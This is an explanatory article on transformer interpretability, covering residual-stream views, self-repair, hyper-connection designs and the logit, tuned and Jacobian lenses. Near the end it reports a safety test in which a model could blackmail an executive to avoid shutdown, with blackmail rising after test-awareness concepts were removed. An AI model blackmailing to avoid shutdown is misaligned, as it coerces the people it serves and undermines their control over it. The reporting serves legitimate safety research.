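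Miller's reply separates two correct views. The *factorised view* is the sum from the previous section, in which each component computes its write from everything it reads. With this view, researchers can change what one component passes to one particular reader, which Miller calls edge patching in *How to do patching fast* (2024). If we remove head A's write from what the MLP reads but leave it in the final state, the lead falls from 1 to 0. If we remove it from the final state but leave it in what the MLP reads, the lead stays at 1. So head A affects the lead only through the MLP.

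In the *unravelled view*, also called the treeified view, each reader gets its own copy of everything upstream, which separates every path from input to output. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) defines this formally. The unravelled model has one copy of the input for each path and gives the same output as the original model when all the copies are equal. Researchers can then change the input to one path without changing the others. The view does not imply that the output is the sum of what the paths would produce separately.

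The unravelled view allows some experiments that are impossible with edge patching, such as running the same MLP on two different inputs and passing both results to the output. But the computation required generally grows exponentially with depth. A residual network with n blocks has 2ⁿ paths, according to *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016). Llama 3.1 8B has 64 blocks, so it has about 18 billion billion paths, even ignoring the separate heads and token positions.

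This view goes back to *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016), a study of image-recognition networks. It reports that performance declined smoothly as the researchers removed paths, and that the paths "do not strongly depend on each other". The LessWrong post expresses doubt that "ensemble" is the right word, because paths that share a component can interact, and removing one may change what another computes. Later researchers have still tried to write residual networks as sums over paths, and *On residual network depth* (2025) mentions one such method, jet expansions. Any such sum needs a rule for dividing a nonlinear component's output among its inputs, or an extra term for whatever the division leaves out.

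### Self-repair

Direct effects can be poor estimates of total effects because later components often change what they write when an earlier one is missing, which compensates for the loss. Researchers call this *self-repair*. They first noticed it in GPT-2 Small, on sentences in which the model has to name the person who receives something. When they removed the heads that normally copy the name, other heads took over part of the copying.

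McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in Chinchilla and named it the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how the direct effect of every later layer changed. In their examples, a later attention layer added more to the top token's score, while MLPs that had been lowering that score lowered it less. This response was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. The model had been trained without dropout, a method of randomly switching off parts of a network during training that some researchers had suspected of causing the effect.

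Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the difference between a head's total and direct effects. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but the logit falls by only 0.2 when they replace the head's output, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in many later layers of several models, but it varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

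Part of this comes from the final normalisation, which usually divides by less when a head is missing. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this makes up for about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. Another part comes from neurons that normally offset some of the head's effect. Suppose a head adds x to a score and a later neuron, responding to the head, subtracts 0.7x. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3x. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in the last MLP often made up for a tenth or more of the head's direct effect, and the neurons responsible differed from prompt to prompt.

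Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation, but they tentatively suggested why it occurs at all. The current state may serve as a guess at the next token, with many layers acting to reduce whatever error remains. If one head fails to do a task, the need for it is still visible in the stream, and a later head can do it instead. But induction heads did not seem to be repaired this way, so the idea covers only some components at best.

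Ahmad and colleagues argue that one mechanism, opposition from later components, explains more than this. When they changed the neurons behind the true-or-false verdict, 68 of the 81 later components they followed responded reliably, and 52 of those moved against the change. These components, which they call *counterweights*, typically opposed the verdict neurons in the intact model as well. On this account, removing a component releases opposition that was already there rather than activating a backup. Normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the response, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate, but the experiments differ. Ahmad and colleagues replaced a neuron's value with one from a matching statement, which may not shrink the state as much as substituting output from unrelated text. They also tested only one task and chose components whose output words related to truth or falsity.

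*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports a result that fits the counterweight account less well. Removing ten heads from GPT-2 XL led to 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.51 came from other components contributing more to the right answer. When the researchers removed twenty or more heads, this extra support was at least twice as large as the effect of weaker suppression. The counterweight account can partly explain this, because Ahmad and colleagues saw counterweights switch from opposing the verdict to supporting it when the change was large enough.

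Self-repair also occurs when nothing is deleted. In Pythia-410M, the same researchers rounded the weights of ten heads to 4 bits, using deliberately poor settings. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54, so the rest of the model made up for about two thirds of the drop.

A small total effect is therefore weak evidence that a component does little in the intact model. Researchers can partly get around this by removing the main components first. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses this method to look for backup heads, measuring how much more important each remaining head becomes. To check the result, the researchers removed the main heads again while holding one candidate at its original output, which shows how much of the repair depended on that candidate. The two measures were positively correlated in 11 of 12 test cases.

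### Interference weights

Connections between components can also be misleading, even in a model simple enough that much of the path algebra is exact. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with no normalisation. They replaced its MLP with a close approximation made of more interpretable units, then multiplied out the virtual weights that connect tokens, positions and these units to one another and to the output. This expanded the model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights.

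The residual stream in this model has only 256 dimensions, so the virtual weights cannot all have their ideal values. Some connections exist only because others share the same space. Turner and colleagues call a connection that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions an *interference weight*. For example, the largest virtual weight from the token "IN" directly to the output raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight can therefore only make predictions worse.

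It does little damage, because other paths nearly always outweigh it. When the model completes "ACETYLCHOLIN" with the correct token, "E", none of its three main paths gives "E" the highest score. The top-scoring token is "Mrs" for the path straight from the current token and its position, "ely" for attention and "ATION" for the MLP. "E" has the highest total score because all three paths score it fairly high.

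Turner and colleagues measured how much each weight changes the output probabilities and whether it improves the predictions. A weight's size alone predicted neither well, although for some units, such as one that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights were the useful ones. Removing the 70 per cent of weights with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only about 0.01, from about 3.3. But nearly half of the weights they sampled were helpful on average. Even in this tiny model, that leaves tens of millions of connections to explain, and Turner and colleagues suspect that progress will depend on finding better units than single tokens and the MLP units they used.

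## Models that weight or split the sum

In a pre-norm model, every write enters the residual stream with a weight of 1 and keeps that weight up to the top layer. Several models released in 2026 use learned weights instead, or keep more than one stream for each token. These designs are meant to fix a problem in deep networks, where each new write changes the stream less as the stream vector grows longer.

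### Why late writes count for less

Suppose every write has length 1 and is perpendicular to everything before it. By Pythagoras' theorem, the stream has length √n after n writes. The second write turns the stream by 45 degrees. After 100 writes the stream has length 10, and one more write turns it by less than 6 degrees. Each block normalises what it reads, so after a small turn the next block receives almost the same input as before. The effect is stronger if the earlier writes point in similar directions. A hundred identical writes produce a stream of length 100, which a perpendicular write turns by about half a degree.

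Late blocks can compensate by writing longer vectors. But normalisation gives every block an input of the same size, so late blocks must learn larger weights to do this, and the longer vectors make the stream longer still. In *Attention Residuals*, Moonshot AI's Kimi Team (2026) observed this pattern in a 27-layer model. The block outputs grew steadily with depth, and the gradients, which training uses to adjust the weights, were disproportionately large in the earliest layers.

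The Kimi Team also cite earlier research in which removing a significant fraction of a model's layers barely raised the loss. We would expect this if late writes count for little, but self-repair could also cause it.

### Several streams for each token

*Hyper-connections*, a design from 2024, give each token several parallel residual streams, usually four. Each has the full width of an ordinary stream, and all of them start as copies of the token's embedding. The attention blocks and MLPs still take in one vector of normal width and produce one, so the design adds little computation. Three sets of weights connect a block to the streams x₁ to xₙ:

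block input = r₁x₁ + r₂x₂ + … + rₙxₙ

new xₛ = Mₛ₁x₁ + Mₛ₂x₂ + … + Mₛₙxₙ + wₛ × block output

The read weights r combine the streams into the block's input. The write weights w set how much of the block's output goes to each stream, and the mixing matrix M moves information between streams. At every block and token position, the model computes all these weights from the current streams and some learned constants. With a single stream and every weight equal to 1, the equations reduce to the plain sum.

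For example, if two streams are (4, 0) and (0, 2) and their read weights are 0.5 and 1, the block reads the weighted sum (2, 2). If the mixing matrix has the rows (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75), mixing turns the streams into (3, 0.5) and (1, 1.5). If the block outputs (0, 2) and the write weights are 1 and 0.5, adding the weighted output to each mixed stream gives (3, 2.5) and (1, 2.5).

Every block mixes the streams, so an early write reaches the top layer multiplied by all the later mixing matrices. If each matrix enlarged the streams by 10 per cent, 100 blocks would enlarge them about 14,000 times, while shrinking them by 10 per cent each time would leave almost nothing. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports this instability in a four-stream model with 27 billion parameters, trained at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The product of the model's mixing matrices could amplify a signal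 about 3,000 times, and the loss jumped unexpectedly around training step 12,000.

In preliminary experiments, hyper-connections lowered the loss by 0.027, and the mixing matrix alone accounted for 0.022 of that. Dropping the mixing would have removed the danger but also most of the benefit, so Xie and colleagues kept the matrix and constrained it. In their version, *manifold-constrained hyper-connections* (mHC), the matrix has no negative entries, and every row and column sums to one.

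Each row sums to one, so each new stream is a weighted average of the old ones and cannot be longer than the longest of them. The columns also sum to one, so mixing preserves the total across streams, which in the example is (4, 2) both before and after. Multiplying two such matrices gives another of the same kind, so both properties hold over any number of layers.

To produce the matrix, the model computes unconstrained numbers and takes their exponentials, which makes them all positive. It then rescales the columns to sum to one, then the rows, and repeats this 20 times. The result satisfies the constraint only approximately, but the largest amplification in the 27-billion-parameter model still fell from about 3,000 to about 1.6.

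That model's final training loss was 0.021 lower than that of the same model with a plain sum. It scored 51.0 on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and 63.4 on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, compared with 43.8 and 59.0 for the plain sum. The unconstrained version scored 48.9 and 63.0, so most of the gain came from having several streams, and the constraint mainly stabilized training. In large-scale training, four streams added 6.7 per cent to the training time.

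The constraint applies only to mixing, so the streams can still grow as blocks write to them. In mHC, a write weight can be anywhere between 0 and 2. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that in a 53-layer model, weights above 1 repeatedly amplified the writes, which led to ever larger outliers in the streams. The developers therefore gradually lowered the upper limit from 2 to 1 during training. *xHC* (2026) uses 16 streams, of which each block updates only four, and reports better results than mHC on models with 18 and 28 billion parameters.

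### Letting each block weight earlier outputs

A block that reads a plain sum cannot recover one earlier write from the total, and the attention block and MLP of a layer cannot weight the earlier writes differently. The Kimi Team removed this limit by storing the embedding v₀ and the output vᵢ of every earlier block separately. Each new block then reads its own mixture:

block input = a₀v₀ + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

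aᵢ = exp(q · norm(vᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(q · norm(vⱼ))

This is the same softmax that attention heads use, but the model applies it across earlier depths at one token position instead of across positions. Each block has its own vector q, which is the same for every token, but the weights still vary between tokens because the stored outputs do. Normalising the outputs before scoring them prevents an output from getting a high weight just because its vector is long.

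The weights sum to one, so the input cannot be longer than the longest stored output, however deep the network is. Training starts with q at zero, which gives every output the same weight, so each block initially reads the average of the earlier outputs. A standard model would use their sum, but the two are identical after the block normalises its input. Training can then move each block away from equal weights.

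Storing every output takes a lot of resources in large models, whose layers are spread across many chips. The practical version therefore adds outputs as usual within each group of consecutive layers and applies the learned weights only to the embedding and the group totals. Using about eight groups kept most of the benefit.

The Kimi Team estimate that a plain-sum model needs 1.25 times as much computation to reach the same loss as this grouped version. They also trained two versions of a model with 48 billion parameters, of which it uses 3 billion for any one token, on 1.4 trillion tokens each. The version with Attention Residuals did at least as well on all 15 benchmarks:

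| Benchmark | Plain sum | Attention Residuals |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 36.9 | 44.4 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 53.5 | 57.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 59.1 | 62.2 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 73.5 | 74.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 52.2 | 52.2 |

GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so chance may explain part of the largest gain. The change in the growth pattern was clearer. Output sizes rose within each group of layers and fell back at the start of the next, and the gradients were much more even across layers. The method lengthened training by less than 4 per cent and slowed typical use by less than 2 per cent.

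It is less clear which part of the design helps. In a 16-layer model, the plain sum had a loss of 1.766, mHC 1.747, the grouped version 1.746 and the full version 1.737. When the full version used the same learned weights for every token, its loss was 1.749. So more than half of the full version's improvement did not require weights that adapt to the text. However, DenseFormer, an earlier design with fixed learned weights, brought no improvement.

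In *Delta Attention Residuals*, Luo, Cai and Hu (2026) found that their own implementation of the method did worse than the plain sum. In a model with 7.6 billion parameters, its perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was 18.58, against 17.43 for the plain sum. But they applied the weights to the running total after each layer, whereas the Kimi Team's definition applies them to the layers' separate outputs. Neighbouring totals are nearly the same, so the softmax had little difference on which to base the weights. When Luo and colleagues kept the plain sum and added a weighted mixture of separate outputs to it, perplexity fell to 16.00. Their training runs lasted only 10,000 steps.

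### Released models

Both designs moved quickly from experiments into large models with public weights, all released in 2026:

| Model | Total parameters | Design |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | mHC |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | mHC |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion | mHC, four streams |
| Motif 3 | 314 billion | mHC with smaller write weights, four streams |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Attention Residuals |
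| AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base | 80 billion | Attention Residuals, groups of four layers |

The technical reports *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), *Motif 3* and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describe the designs of those models. The machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka describes the design of GLM-5.3-Flash in *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*. Moonshot AI names Attention Residuals as one of K3's two main architectural updates in its announcement on the Kimi website.

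The company released K3's weights in July and those of its successor, K3.1 Pro, in November. The change Raschka describes between the two in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* affects how 24 of the 93 layers attend to other tokens, not how outputs combine across layers. In an article also titled *Attention Residuals*, Raschka writes that the released version of Kimi Linear, the 2025 model that K3 scales up, still used plain addition.

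Companies with closed models rarely publish such details, so these designs may be more common than the table suggests. Much interpretability research still uses GPT-2, Llama and similar models, which have the plain sum.

### Which interpretability methods carry over

"Read" and "write" remain useful terms for all these models. In *Depth Memory*, González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues (2026) describe the designs as different ways to store and retrieve information across layers. In a standard model, a block reads the whole stream and writes by adding to it. With mHC, it reads a weighted combination of a fixed number of streams and writes by adding to each of them. With Attention Residuals, it reads from a list of earlier outputs and writes by appending its own.

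Direct logit attribution still works if researchers record the weights. With Attention Residuals, the model forms a final weighted mixture before it scores possible next tokens. A component's contribution to a token's score is therefore the dot product of its write with the token's unembedding vector, times the weight of the component's group (again leaving out the final normalisation). With mHC, researchers have to multiply each write by its write weights, all the later mixing matrices and the weights that combine the streams at the end.

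The column constraint would simplify this for a model that added its streams equally at the end. In the two-stream example, the total changed from (4, 2) to (4, 5), which is the old total plus 1.5 times the block's output. The mixing matrix does not affect this total, so only the write weights matter. In practice the columns sum to one only approximately, and the small errors build up over many layers.

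In both designs the weights depend on what earlier components wrote, so removing a component would change them, just as it changes the divisor in the final normalisation. Attribution treats the weights as fixed, which is another reason a component's direct contribution differs from the effect of removing it.

Activation patching requires more replacements in these models. In a standard model, replacing one state replaces everything that later layers receive from the layers below at that token position. In an mHC model, researchers have to replace all the streams to get the same effect. With Attention Residuals, they have to replace every stored output, or later blocks will still read the original information.

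Steering also works differently in these models. If researchers add the same vector to every stream of an mHC model, mixing leaves it intact because the rows sum to one. If they add it to only one stream, mixing spreads it across streams. In the example, three quarters of a vector added to the first stream would stay there, and a quarter would move to the second. With Attention Residuals, a vector added to one block's input does not carry forward by itself, because the next block forms a new mixture from the stored outputs. To make it last, researchers would have to add it to a stored output, and each later block would still weight it differently.

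Researchers training a probe have to decide what to use as the model's state. At the last prompt token of Motif 3, they could use all four streams side by side, which is 16,384 numbers, or the average of the streams, which is 4,096. Averaging loses little information if the streams are nearly the same, but similar streams may still have different effects.

In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) tested this on a four-stream mHC model with 781 million parameters, which they trained because no trained mHC model was public at the time. In the middle layers, the streams formed two groups. Streams within a group had similar contents, and the differences between groups faded by the last layer. The researchers then set two streams to zero at a given layer, restored one of them, and measured how far the next-token probabilities returned toward their original values.

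They numbered the streams 0 to 3. When they removed streams 0 and 2, restoring only stream 0 undid 81 per cent of the damage and restoring only stream 2 undid 75 per cent, averaged over layers. Streams 1 and 3 were less interchangeable, even though their contents were fairly similar. Restoring stream 3 undid 82 per cent of the damage, but restoring stream 1 undid only 67 per cent. Replacing a single stream with the one from a slightly different prompt had a larger effect for streams 0 and 2 than for 1 and 3.

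Peng and colleagues kept the read, write and mixing weights at their original values during the removals, so the results leave out any effect a stream has by changing those weights. Their model was also weak, passing a knowledge check on only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts, so they measured changes in all the next-token probabilities instead of counting correct answers.

Training partly determines how similar the streams are. In *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, Agarwal, Maitri and colleagues (2026) added streams to ModernBERT, a general-purpose model that turns text into vectors. The streams started as identical copies, and the researchers then trained the model for text search. The streams stayed very similar at every layer when all of them served both exact-word search and search by meaning. When the researchers instead assigned half of the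 streams to each task, the two halves diverged in the last few layers and search results improved. The improvement remained when the researchers turned off mixing between streams, so it came from the read and write weights.

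## Reading words from a state in the middle of the network

Halfway through Llama 3.1 8B, the state at a token position is a partial sum, because the last 16 layers have not added anything yet. But it has as many numbers as the final state, so researchers can apply the steps that normally follow the last layer and see which words score highest. A *lens* is a fixed map that turns a middle state into a ranked list of words.

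### The logit lens

The simplest lens applies the model's own final normalisation and unembedding matrix U to a middle state h:

logit lens(h) = softmax(U × norm(h))

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, credit this method to the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. In 2020, nostalgebraist tried it on GPT-2 and found that the predictions moved fairly steadily towards the model's final prediction from layer to layer.

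The three-dimensional model from the earlier sections shows what the lens does. Its unembedding vectors were (0, 1, 1) for "Paris" and (1, 1, 0) for "Rome":

| Last component to write | Partial sum | Paris | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Head A | (1, 2, 0) | 2 | 3 |
| Head B | (1, 1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| MLP | (2, 1, 3) | 4 | 3 |

The table leaves out normalisation, but this doesn't change which city scores higher. The lens ranks Rome first until head B writes, then gives a tie, and ranks Paris first only after the MLP.

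The logit lens shows what the model would predict if every later component wrote nothing. This is informative only if all layers use the same coordinates, so that the direction that raises the logit for "Paris" at the top layer also represents Paris in the middle. Residual connections make this plausible, because they carry what each layer writes forward unchanged. But a middle layer can also store the city along a different direction, which later components convert into the direction for the output word.

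Belrose and colleagues found that the lens works poorly on several model families, including GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT. In BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the lens's top word was often the input token in more than half the layers. The lens also consistently gave some words too much probability. To measure this bias, they calculated the gap, in bits, between the lens's average word probabilities and the model's own. The gap was 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, compared with 0.0068 bits between the final predictions of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B.

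They give two reasons for these failures. The later writes are not zero on average, so leaving them out may remove something the final steps rely on. The coordinates also drift with depth, and a few very large ones appear only at some layers.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues correct both problems with a learned matrix A and a learned vector b for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = logit lens(A × h + b)

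The vector b makes up for the average of the missing writes, and the matrix A converts the layer's coordinates into those of the top layer. The researchers leave the model unchanged and train A and b to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. They use the model's probabilities as the target, instead of the word that actually came next, so that training doesn't reward the lens for learning more than the model has.

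In tests on models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted text much better than the logit lens and had far less bias. A map trained for one layer usually worked on nearby layers, and maps trained on LLaMA 13B worked well on Vicuna, a chat model made from it.

But a lens trained to match the output may miss the steps that lead to it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tried the tuned lens on prompts that require an unstated intermediate step. To reach the answer "red" on one of these, the model first had to identify Mars. The tuned lens ranked "red" first at every layer from a little over a third of the way up the network, and "Mars" appeared lower on the list, if at all. In the first third of the network, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from the vector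 b, which is the same for every input.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, proposed the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, in July 2026. Suppose we add a small vector to a middle state at position t and let the rest of the model respond. The final state changes at position t and possibly at every later position. For a small enough vector, each of these changes is a matrix multiplied by that vector. This matrix of derivatives is the Jacobian. The lens uses its average:

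J = average of ∂(final state at position t′) / ∂(middle state at position t)

J-lens(h) = softmax(U × norm(J × h))

The average covers every position t, every position t′ at or after t, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, from text similar to the model's original training data. It gives one matrix per layer, which researchers can compute once and apply to any prompt. If J were the identity matrix, this method would be the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues took the "final" state from just before the last layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5, their main test model, because including that layer sometimes made the word lists noisier.

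The MLP in the three-dimensional model adds (2, 0, 4) for each unit by which the second coordinate exceeds 0.5. If it is active in a quarter of contexts, one more unit of that coordinate changes the final state on average by (0, 1, 0) + ¼ × (2, 0, 4), or (0.5, 1, 1). The other two coordinates pass through unchanged. So J turns the state after head B from (1, 1, 1) into (1.5, 1, 2), which gives Paris a score of 3 and Rome 2.5. The J-lens already puts Paris ahead by 0.5, while the logit lens gives a tie. The real lead will be 1 because the MLP's effect on this prompt differs from its average effect.

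The derivative for a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to put a concept into words with how it uses the concept in that particular prompt. Gurnee and colleagues average over contexts to keep only the general tendency.

The logit lens scores candidates for the next token only, but a state can also contain information that the model will retrieve through attention much later. Including later positions in the average can capture this information. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, Neel Nanda (2026) of Google DeepMind gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model recalls "basketball" when it processes "Jordan", although "basketball" is an unlikely next word there. If a direction in the state at "Jordan" makes the model more likely to say "basketball" after "of", this effect counts towards the average.

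Such a state therefore tends to make the model say the words near the top of the J-lens list at some point, if the occasion arises. At the last prompt token, a word near the top could come from the middle of the reply, or the model might never write it. Future Lens, an earlier method, instead predicts particular later tokens. According to Nanda, versions of the J-lens that used only the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens in tests by Gurnee and colleagues, so most of the measured gain came from using later positions.

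However, "at some point" often means soon. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, measured the size of the derivative for each pair of positions. Most of the largest values were for a position's effect on itself or its neighbours, or involved a few key positions that affected, or were affected by, many others. The lens recovered intermediate concepts better when they averaged over only the 10 to 20 per cent of positions with the largest values.

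### An example: counting and introspecting

Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "Count to five and introspect deeply." The model counted to five and wrote nothing about introspection. As it counted, the J-lens list contained words about the task, such as "counting", and about progress through it, such as "halfway" and "done". Neither "halfway" nor "done" appears in the prompt or the reply.

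Words related to introspection, including "thoughts", "AI", "claude" and "consciousness", also ranked near the top. In the last few layers, the next token of the count replaced them. So the instruction to introspect affected the middle states even though its effect didn't show in the reply. These words alone don't prove that the model was examining its own states, because an instruction that mentions introspection could bring up related words either way.

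### How the readable words change with depth

Gurnee and colleagues number layers from 0 to 100, as percentages of the way up the network, and describe three bands:

| Layers | What the J-lens shows | Their name for the band |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to about 38 | Mostly noise | Sensory |
| About 38 to 92 | Abstract concepts and intermediate results | Workspace |
| About 92 to 100 | The token the model is about to produce | Motor |

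In the middle band, the same word tends to stay at the top of the list over several neighbouring positions, but in the last few layers it changes with each token. The list's agreement with the model's next token rises slowly through the middle and then steeply at the end. The boundaries between bands are less sharp in some models.

On one arithmetic prompt, the intermediate results appeared in the middle band in the order of the calculation. Claude Opus 4.5 had to complete "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". The first intermediate result, 21, reached the top of the list around layer 71, and 42 followed about eight layers later. The answer, 49, ranked first only in the final layers.

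*J-Space* (Louapre, 2026) compared the J-lens with the logit lens on Gemma-3-4B, an open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The J-lens showed "spiders" from layer 21 and ranked it first in layers 22 to 24. After that, it showed words such as "legs" and "claws". With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" appeared at layer 29.

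The early layers may look empty because they contain no concepts that the model could put into words, or because the J-lens cannot read them. To look for a change at layer 38 without the lens, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the embedding of a country's name with a blend of two countries' embeddings. In the early layers, the state shifted smoothly as they changed the proportions. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them.

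This suggests that the model itself changes at that depth, but readable concepts could still exist earlier. Yan and colleagues found in Qwen3-8B that the J-lens's approximation errors are largest in the early layers, where the most nonlinear computation remains. So at least part of the noise probably comes from the lens.

### Swapping one concept for another

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses the concepts that the J-lens shows by changing them. Each word has a *J-lens vector* at each layer, whose dot product with the state gives the word's score before normalisation. In the three-dimensional example, the vector for Paris is (0, 2, 1), and its dot product with the state (1, 1, 1) is 3, as before. To replace one concept with another, they measured how much of each word's vector was in the state, swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the state unchanged. If the two vectors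 were (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the state (5, 1, 3) would become (1, 5, 3).

Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in the middle layers, the answer changed to "6", although neither animal's name appears in the prompt. Across 50 prompts with a similar hidden step, such swaps produced the matching answer in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

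Swapping the hidden concepts took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the answers, as we would expect if the model computes the answer from the concept. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that the vector for "spider" contains some of the vector for "8", so that the swap changes the answer directly.

The same vector can also affect several kinds of answer. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers for the capital to Beijing, the language to Chinese and the continent to Asia. Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Most failures involved concepts that had scored weakly in the lens before the swap. Number words did worst, either because the model handles small numbers differently or because it stores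 them along directions that the lens doesn't capture.

### The J-space

There are more J-lens vectors than dimensions, so adding enough of them together can produce almost any state. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the *J-space* as the set of states that are sums of positive amounts of only a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25. In the middle layers, these sums account for no more than about 10 per cent of the variance of the states.

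To test how much this small part matters, they built vectors for concepts without using the lens. They took states from prompts that involve a concept and subtracted the average for other concepts. They then split each vector into its J-space part and the remainder, and repeated the swaps with each part on its own:

| Test | J-lens vectors | J-space part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose an item, such as a sport, and name it | 88% | 59% | 5% |
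| Answer a question with a hidden step | 60% | 61% | 28% |

In the first test, a swap counted as successful if the new item was among the model's five most probable words, and in the second only if the new answer ranked first. The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance in the first test and typically 10 to 15 per cent in the second. Some of the remainder's effect also seemed to pass through the J-space, because the 28 per cent fell to 6 per cent when the researchers kept the concept's J-space content at its original values.

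Other tasks hardly depended on this content. Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's internal state at the question that followed. The model then named French as the language and Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. So a concept can appear in the J-lens list without affecting the model's current task.

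Removing the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each position had a similarly uneven effect. The researchers kept the vectors for words the model was about to say, so that the removal would not just block its output. When they removed vectors across the widest range of layers, accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell to near zero, while performance on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions barely changed. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working.

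Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens on a safety test in which Sonnet 4.5 is an email assistant that could blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared in the list while the model was still reading the prompt. After the researchers removed the vectors for these and similar words, the model wrote that the scenario was a test in 3 per cent of runs, down from 71 per cent, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. Nanda is cautious about this result because the removal may just stop the model from writing words such as "fake", and what it has already written influences what it does next.

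### What the lens can miss

The J-lens can only identify concepts that correspond to a single token. "Prompt injection", a hidden instruction meant to hijack a model, shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and the researcher has to connect the two. Its list of tokens also doesn't show how the concepts relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a state about a spider's legs or from one about eight spiders. Gurnee and colleagues report that they can't make sense of some lists and don't know why.

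A further difficulty is that the lens replaces nonlinear layers with one average matrix. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, point out that an average of derivatives need not resemble any of the derivatives that went into it, and they show this for four open models. They prove that the lens amplifies a direction by the product of three quantities:

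amplification = average size of the effect × consistency across later positions × consistency across contexts

A direction can have a large effect on every prompt, but if that effect differs from prompt to prompt, it can nearly cancel out in the average. An instruction such as "today is opposite day" could change a concept's effect in this way. None of the three quantities depends on how much variance a direction explains, so the J-space can matter a great deal even if it makes up a small part of the state.

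Yan and colleagues offer another interpretation. If states followed a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, the average derivative would equal the best linear prediction of the average final state at the current and later positions. Ostrow and colleagues object that real states are far from Gaussian, partly because of the few huge coordinates described earlier, though Yan and colleagues include an error term for this. The departure from a Gaussian distribution also helps explain why the J-lens and a fitted linear map can give different words. Nanda argues that a fitted map also picks up whatever tends to accompany a concept, including conclusions the model has yet to compute, while a derivative measures the effect of slightly increasing the concept itself.

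### Replications on open models

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia reproduced several of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B with only 25 prompts. That is probably enough, since Gurnee and colleagues found that even 10 prompts gave a better lens than the logit lens or the tuned lens. But on some of the Qwen prompts, swapping the hidden concept was about as effective as swapping the answer, so the swap is weaker evidence there that the model works out the concept first and then uses it to get the answer.

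The Qwen experiments also show how much the lens's results depend on the model's vocabulary. Qwen has single Chinese tokens for phrases such as "what does it mean", and these ranked highly at the end of ambiguous sentences. Steering against them made the model worse at working out the context. Nanda suspects that English-language models contain similar concepts, which the lens misses because no single token names them. These results are preliminary, and the steering may have disrupted the model in other ways.

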